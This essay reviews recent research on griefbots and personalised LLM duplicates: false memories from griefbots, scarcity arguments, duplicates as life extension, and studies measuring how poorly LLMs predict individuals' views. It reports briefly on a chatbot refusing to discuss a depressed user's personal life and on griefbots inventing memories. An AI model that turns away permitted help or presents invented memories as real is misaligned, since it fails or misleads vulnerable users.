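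The memories a griefbot describes may be false. When a woman showed her grandmother's duplicate an old photo, it described a windy day when she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the machine had made it up. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion". A griefbot makes true and invented statements in the same voice, so the ones a user recognises make the others believable. Ward thinks better design could reduce the risk. False memories are a particular problem for the second benefit, because a daughter could end up faithful to values that her father never held.

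In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Voinea's demand for reminders. Sixteen bereaved people talked for about twenty minutes with each of two chatbots, which the researchers had set up from the participants' descriptions of a dead relative or friend. One chatbot spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person, like a family archivist. Several participants called the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa" anyway. They also cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. An occasional reminder about consciousness may have little effect if people ignore a distinction built into every sentence.

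Participants were mostly positive, but many worried that they or others might come to depend on the chatbot. They had only one session each, with a researcher present, so it is not known whether they would have become dependent on it.

Neither study compared users with mourners who didn't use griefbots, or measured changes in anyone's identity. Li and Lan recruited through social media groups that discuss digital mourning, which probably attracted enthusiasts, and they say the long-term clinical effects are unclear. Other recent research is further from actual use. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026) is about what people expect of griefbots, and *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning* (Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, 2026) relies on press reports about users and interviews with potential users. None of this work documents a case of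 identity subversion.

Li and Lan's interviews are relevant to the suggestion about counsellors because 17 of the 26 users had made their griefbot with Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Rules for specialist griefbot companies wouldn't have applied to them, and no therapist could have stopped them from typing in a description of the dead person.

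## Personalised language models and the Oxford collaboration

Since 2024 Voinea and her Oxford colleagues have looked beyond griefbots and asked whether a personalised LLM could also stand in for a living friend, finish a dead novelist's book or help people work out what they value. Each of these uses depends on the model copying a particular person reasonably well. There is much more evidence on this now than in 2024, when there was little, and most of it is discouraging.

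### Relational scarcity

Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, took seriously the worry that people might be worth less if software can copy them, because many ethicists think scarcity adds to the value of a life. They distinguished two kinds of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity is the limit on how many goals one person can serve, since nobody can be in two places at once or work forever. Intrinsic scarcity is the uniqueness of each person's identity and experiences, which means that even an identical conjoined twin who had seen almost everything you had seen couldn't replace you if you died.

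Danaher and Nyholm concluded that duplicates may reduce instrumental scarcity, with widely varying effects on a person's value. For example, a lecturer with a thousand duplicates could reach more students, but she might also flood the market for her lectures. They thought duplicates would not reduce intrinsic scarcity and might even increase it by making the original seem more special.

Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied that October in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (2024). They agreed with most of the argument, though they complained in a footnote that "intrinsic scarcity" sometimes meant being a unique individual and sometimes meant having a subjective point of view. Their main addition was relational scarcity, the limits on how many meaningful relationships a person can keep up and how deep those relationships can be. According to the contribution statement,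 Voinea and Porsdam Mann wrote the first draft after discussions with Earp, who also made the final revisions.

They think duplicates could help with the quantitative side, the number of relationships a person can have. An influencer's duplicate can chat with thousands of fans at once. The fans get advice and entertainment that she'd never have time to give them herself, and she gets money and attention. These are instrumental benefits, the practical things people get from knowing each other.

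The qualitative side is depth, which takes time, attention and emotional energy. Voinea and her colleagues think duplicates have no direct effect on it. Suppose your duplicate talks to your close friend Eve in your place. You don't experience the conversation and may not know what it was about, and Eve is talking to an imitation of you. They think a relationship is valuable in itself only if both people experience it, usually building up shared memories, so neither of you gets that value here.

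Duplicates could have an indirect effect, though, by taking over routine conversations and giving people more time for the relationships they value most. Voinea and her co-authors also imagine a lonely grandparent abroad who talks to a grandchild's duplicate between video calls. The grandchild could receive a summary of each conversation, which they admit isn't ideal.

The Eve example is convincing, but it has little to do with scarcity. A duplicate is never short of time, but it can't be a friend in the full sense because it experiences nothing. The hope about freed time depends on how people use that time. An influencer whose duplicate talks to her fans may well use the time to record more videos.

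Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, argued that the starting claim, that duplicates make people less valuable, "has no support". If he's right, Voinea's commentary would be little affected, since it bases the value of a friendship on shared experience rather than on a shortage of friends.

Nyholm answered both critics the following month, this time without Danaher. In the abstract of his reply, *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024), he describes the question he and Danaher had originally asked as how duplication "might be seen as affecting" people's value. That is weaker than the claim Lundgren attacked. In the first paper, Nyholm and Danaher had also called the threat plausible only at first sight, and open to dispute.

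The Munich philosopher Benjamin Lange extended the debate to groups in *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity*, which distinguishes organised groups, such as boards and sports teams, from groups with shared features, such as cultural communities. Duplicates could fill empty seats on a board and keep it running. But an online gaming team made up of duplicates would lose the camaraderie that made playing together worthwhile, and a community that used them to spread its traditions might dilute what those traditions mean. The appendix of the Voinea commentary suggests that duplicates could help preserve endangered languages and cultural practices. Lange's argument is a useful corrective, because a duplicate might preserve the words of a language while giving people less reason to speak it to each other.

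### A second-best way of living longer

*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, on which Voinea is the third of seven authors, starts from the reasons people might have for wanting to live past the current limit of about 120 years. The authors discuss three:

1. **Experience:** to go on having conscious experiences, especially good ones.
2. **Legacy:** to make a lasting contribution and shape the future.
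3. **Relationships:** to support particular people and keep up relationships with them.

The authors assume that current and near-future LLMs have no subjective experience, so a duplicate couldn't serve the first aim, but they think it could partly serve the other two. The third is closest to Voinea's own work, and they cite her papers when they discuss it.

Their main example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her last book. She trains a model on everything she has written, adds a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run it after her death. The model writes the remaining 20% in her style. It has no intentions of its own, but it follows hers, and she would have approved of the result. They think it's reasonable to say that she finished the novel through her duplicate. She doesn't need to experience this for her wish to come true, just as a soldier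 can want his side to win a war that he won't survive.

The paper draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit to examine whether she would have a selfish reason to care about the duplicate. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memories, beliefs, desires and personality, which he called Relation-R. He thought this would be enough even if a machine destroyed your body and rebuilt it on Mars. Jeff McMahan disagreed, arguing that the physical continuity of the brain matters too. The paper adds Relation-D, the same pattern of memories and traits in something with no inner life.

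They test it with a version of one of McMahan's thought experiments. A nuclear missile is about to hit the Pentagon, where you work, and a machine can create a living replica of you in Alaska. McMahan thinks most people would rather leave a replica than nothing. Now suppose that machine is broken, and the only working one would build a perfect digital duplicate from everything you've ever said or written. They aren't sure whether you would press the button for your own sake. They tentatively rank brain continuity as the best reason for self-interested concern, followed by Relation-R and then Relation-D. But all three come in degrees, so a strong Relation-D could sometimes outweigh a weak connection to one's own future self. The novelist might therefore sensibly spend her last lucid months training the duplicate instead of rushing the book.

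That works for the novel because another writer can complete an unfinished book. It's less persuasive as a guide to research funding. The paper suggests that governments already funding work on longer lives might give duplicates higher priority, as a "second-best" option. But a duplicate is a poor substitute for a longer life if people mostly want to be there for the extra years.

In *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, an editorial in the same issue of *The American Journal of Bioethics*, Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025) object that we can't simply add up the benefits and harms. They believe that, in grieving, people partly determine what they've lost. If most bereaved people used griefbots, loss itself would change, and so might the standards people use to judge whether the change was good. We can't know those standards in advance.

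This would apply to many technologies that change human relationships, including the telephone, so it can't be a reason to reject duplicates altogether. It does count against the language of second-best, which assumes that the goods stay the same while the means of getting them changes.

### A model as an aid to self-knowledge

Many people can't say what they value until they have to choose. Someone who cares about both the climate and a family who live a long flight away may discover which matters more only when deciding whether to book a ticket. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Voinea and two co-authors argue that people learn about themselves not just by looking inward but also by drawing inferences from what they've done, as their friends do about them. Choices also shape values, so the values change over time.

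They think earlier proposals for artificial moral advisers missed this. Two of them, Giubilini and Savulescu, had made one such proposal, an app that relied on the values users stated. The new proposal, a hypothetical system called iSAGE, would infer those values instead. Users would choose what to train it on, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas, and perhaps records of their behaviour. When asked for advice, iSAGE would describe what someone with that history tends to prioritise and would probably do now. It would also give its reasons and level of confidence, so that the user could disagree.

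In their example, Alex cares about her family and phones her parents every week. Then she gets a job with long hours and a lot of travel. iSAGE, which has access to her calendar and email, points out that her visits are getting rarer and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also notes that career has overtaken family among her priorities over the past year, so she can ask herself whether that's who she wants to be.

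Alex's priorities may have changed, or she may have a demanding boss and feel terrible about it, which a calendar can't show. The authors acknowledge that a system like this may neglect whatever is hard to measure. They also mention, in a single sentence, that it could undermine people's authority over themselves and produce self-fulfilling prophecies. These risks deserve more discussion, because the authors' own theory makes them worse. If choices shape values, and Alex starts choosing as a career-minded person because iSAGE described her as one, a mistaken description could become true. Letting users reject the description helps those who already know their own minds, but the system is meant for people who don't.

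The paper is also in tension with one Voinea wrote the same year with Landes and Uszkai, which favoured a "Socratic" adviser that questions its users. In the iSAGE paper, she and her co-authors criticise Socratic advisers for concentrating on rigorous reasoning, which may leave too little room for emotion. iSAGE is also meant to prompt reflection, but it would tell people what to do as well.

### Different norms for different relationships

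In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) take a broader view of what AI systems owe their users. The paper has more than sixty authors, including Nyholm and Lange. Voinea is in the alphabetical part of the list, so it is impossible to tell how much she contributed.

The authors start with a user who tells a chatbot that she's lonely and depressed. It replies that it can't discuss her personal life and suggests looking elsewhere. This would be a serious failure in a mental health app, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. The appropriate response depends on the chatbot's role, and the authors analyse roles by four functions that human relationships can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In a hierarchy, for instance, a boss may give orders to an employee, but not the other way round.

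They then ask how far these norms apply to something that never tires and probably feels nothing. A chatbot can be available all night, unlike a human friend, but users may come to expect the same from people. The authors also stress that relationships with AI are "layered", because a company sits between the user and the system and shapes their interactions. The digital mother in Voinea's paper on practical identity, who recommends weight-loss tea, is an extreme case.

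### How accurately can a model copy a person?

The best-known evidence that models can copy individuals dates from 2024. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, gave the transcripts to an LLM, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as each person would. They reported an accuracy of 85%, which they calculated by dividing the model's raw accuracy by the participants' own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later. Many people misread the figure as the share of answers the model got right. The adjustment is a reasonable way to allow for people changing their minds, but it makes the number bigger. In a later study that used the same kind of ratio, a relative accuracy of 88% corresponded to a raw accuracy of 72%.

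Peng, Brucks and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026). They built duplicates of 1,784 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The people and their duplicates then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular news article. The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their duplicate's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If you answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and your duplicate answers 6, the gap is one sixth and the accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had duplicates that did the same.

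| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| LLM with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| LLM with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| LLM with the full set of survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 it scored with no information about the person. The hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is about as weak as the link between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues planned the correlation measure in advance and added the comparisons in the table later, so the comparisons are more exploratory.

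Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well without knowing much about anyone. They split each answer into four parts:

*answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view on this question + noise*

People differ in their general tendency, with some giving higher answers to almost everything, and in their particular views, such as liking jazz but disliking coriander more than most people do. A model that always predicts the average can do well on accuracy because most people aren't far from it. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average of other people's answers beat the LLM. This comparison is slightly unfair to the LLM, which hadn't seen those answers, but it shows that a high accuracy score proves little.

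One dataset included people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate stable views from noise. Particular views made up 54.8% of the variation around the average, general tendencies made up 6.4%, and noise made up the rest. The LLM recovered about a tenth of the particular views. People's own earlier answers recovered 58%, so most of what the model missed was recoverable.

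Better technology may recover more of a person's particular views, but the obvious improvements haven't helped so far. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1 in this analysis. Fine-tuning, one of the two methods that Voinea and her co-authors recommend, made the answers more varied but no closer to those of the person being modelled. The results depended heavily on the topic. The LLM recovered about a quarter of people's particular views on questions about which policies they supported, and less than 1% on the remaining questions. That offers some hope for an adviser like iSAGE, since political and moral views are fairly close, but a quarter isn't much to base moral advice on.

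These duplicates were made from questionnaires, whereas those imagined in Voinea's papers are made from letters, messages and conversations. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) came closer to this by building a duplicate of one co-author from ten years of his messages. They tested it on 20 of his friends and colleagues, who each chatted by text with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes and had to say which was the real one. When the choice was between the duplicate and a friend imitating him, they chose the duplicate in 7 of 10 rounds. When he took part, they chose him over the duplicate in 13 of 20.

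The samples are so small that guessing could explain both results. The rules also helped the duplicate, because players had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and couldn't ask about shared memories. Still, the duplicate did well enough to suggest that sounding like someone is easier than knowing what they think. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another test, also based on a decade of someone's private messages, in which duplicates did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. Fine-tuning captured everyday style better, while retrieval did better on personal opinions, which supports the Oxford group's idea of combining the two.

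The evidence is therefore a bigger problem for iSAGE than for the novelist's duplicate. The novelist supplies a detailed outline, so her duplicate mainly has to reproduce her style. iSAGE has to capture what a user thinks, which is what the models do worst.

### The newest joint papers

Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp have since questioned the popular name for these systems, "digital twins". In *Digital Twins or AI SIMs?* they propose "AI SIM", short for AI Simulation of an Individual Mind. Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen, in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, welcome the clarification but prefer a spectrum that runs from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. "Twin" comes from engineering, where it means a computer model that precisely mirrors a physical system. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* argues that the word gives companies' claims an air of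 scientific credibility. Given the results above, "simulation" seems more accurate.

Voinea is also second author, after Hurshman, of *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, an attempt at international agreement that first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. Her co-authors include Nyholm, Lange and several of her Bucharest colleagues. They propose a framework based on reducing harm, in which the weight of each moral concern can differ between, say, medicine and entertainment.

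The most ambitious proposal, from August 2026, is in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), with Voinea as third author. The paper discusses decisions such as becoming a parent or emigrating, which can change the values people use to judge the outcome. Statistics describe the average person, friends can only report their own experience, and imagination depends on mood. The paper proposes a hypothetical "digital life model", which would place a person's duplicate in a simulation of their circumstances and run it perhaps hundreds of times. The user could then read accounts written from the perspective of various future selves and consider whether she can accept their values now, since she might be happy in a cult and still have good reason not to join it.

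The paper admits that this may not be feasible. In favour of the idea, it cites a small study in which machine learning predicted people's hypothetical medical choices better than most human surrogates did. It also cites Park's result, but describes it as 85% accuracy, "comparable to" people's consistency over two weeks. The 85% is already adjusted for that consistency, so this description makes the models sound more accurate than they were.

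They compare their forecasts to a weather forecast, which can be right about a 70% chance of rain whether or not it rains that day, because we judge forecasters over many days. But most people decide only once or twice whether to become a parent, so researchers would have to check the forecasts across many users. A model that mostly predicted the average could pass that check, but it would give its users the population statistics they had hoped to improve on, written in the voice of their future selves.
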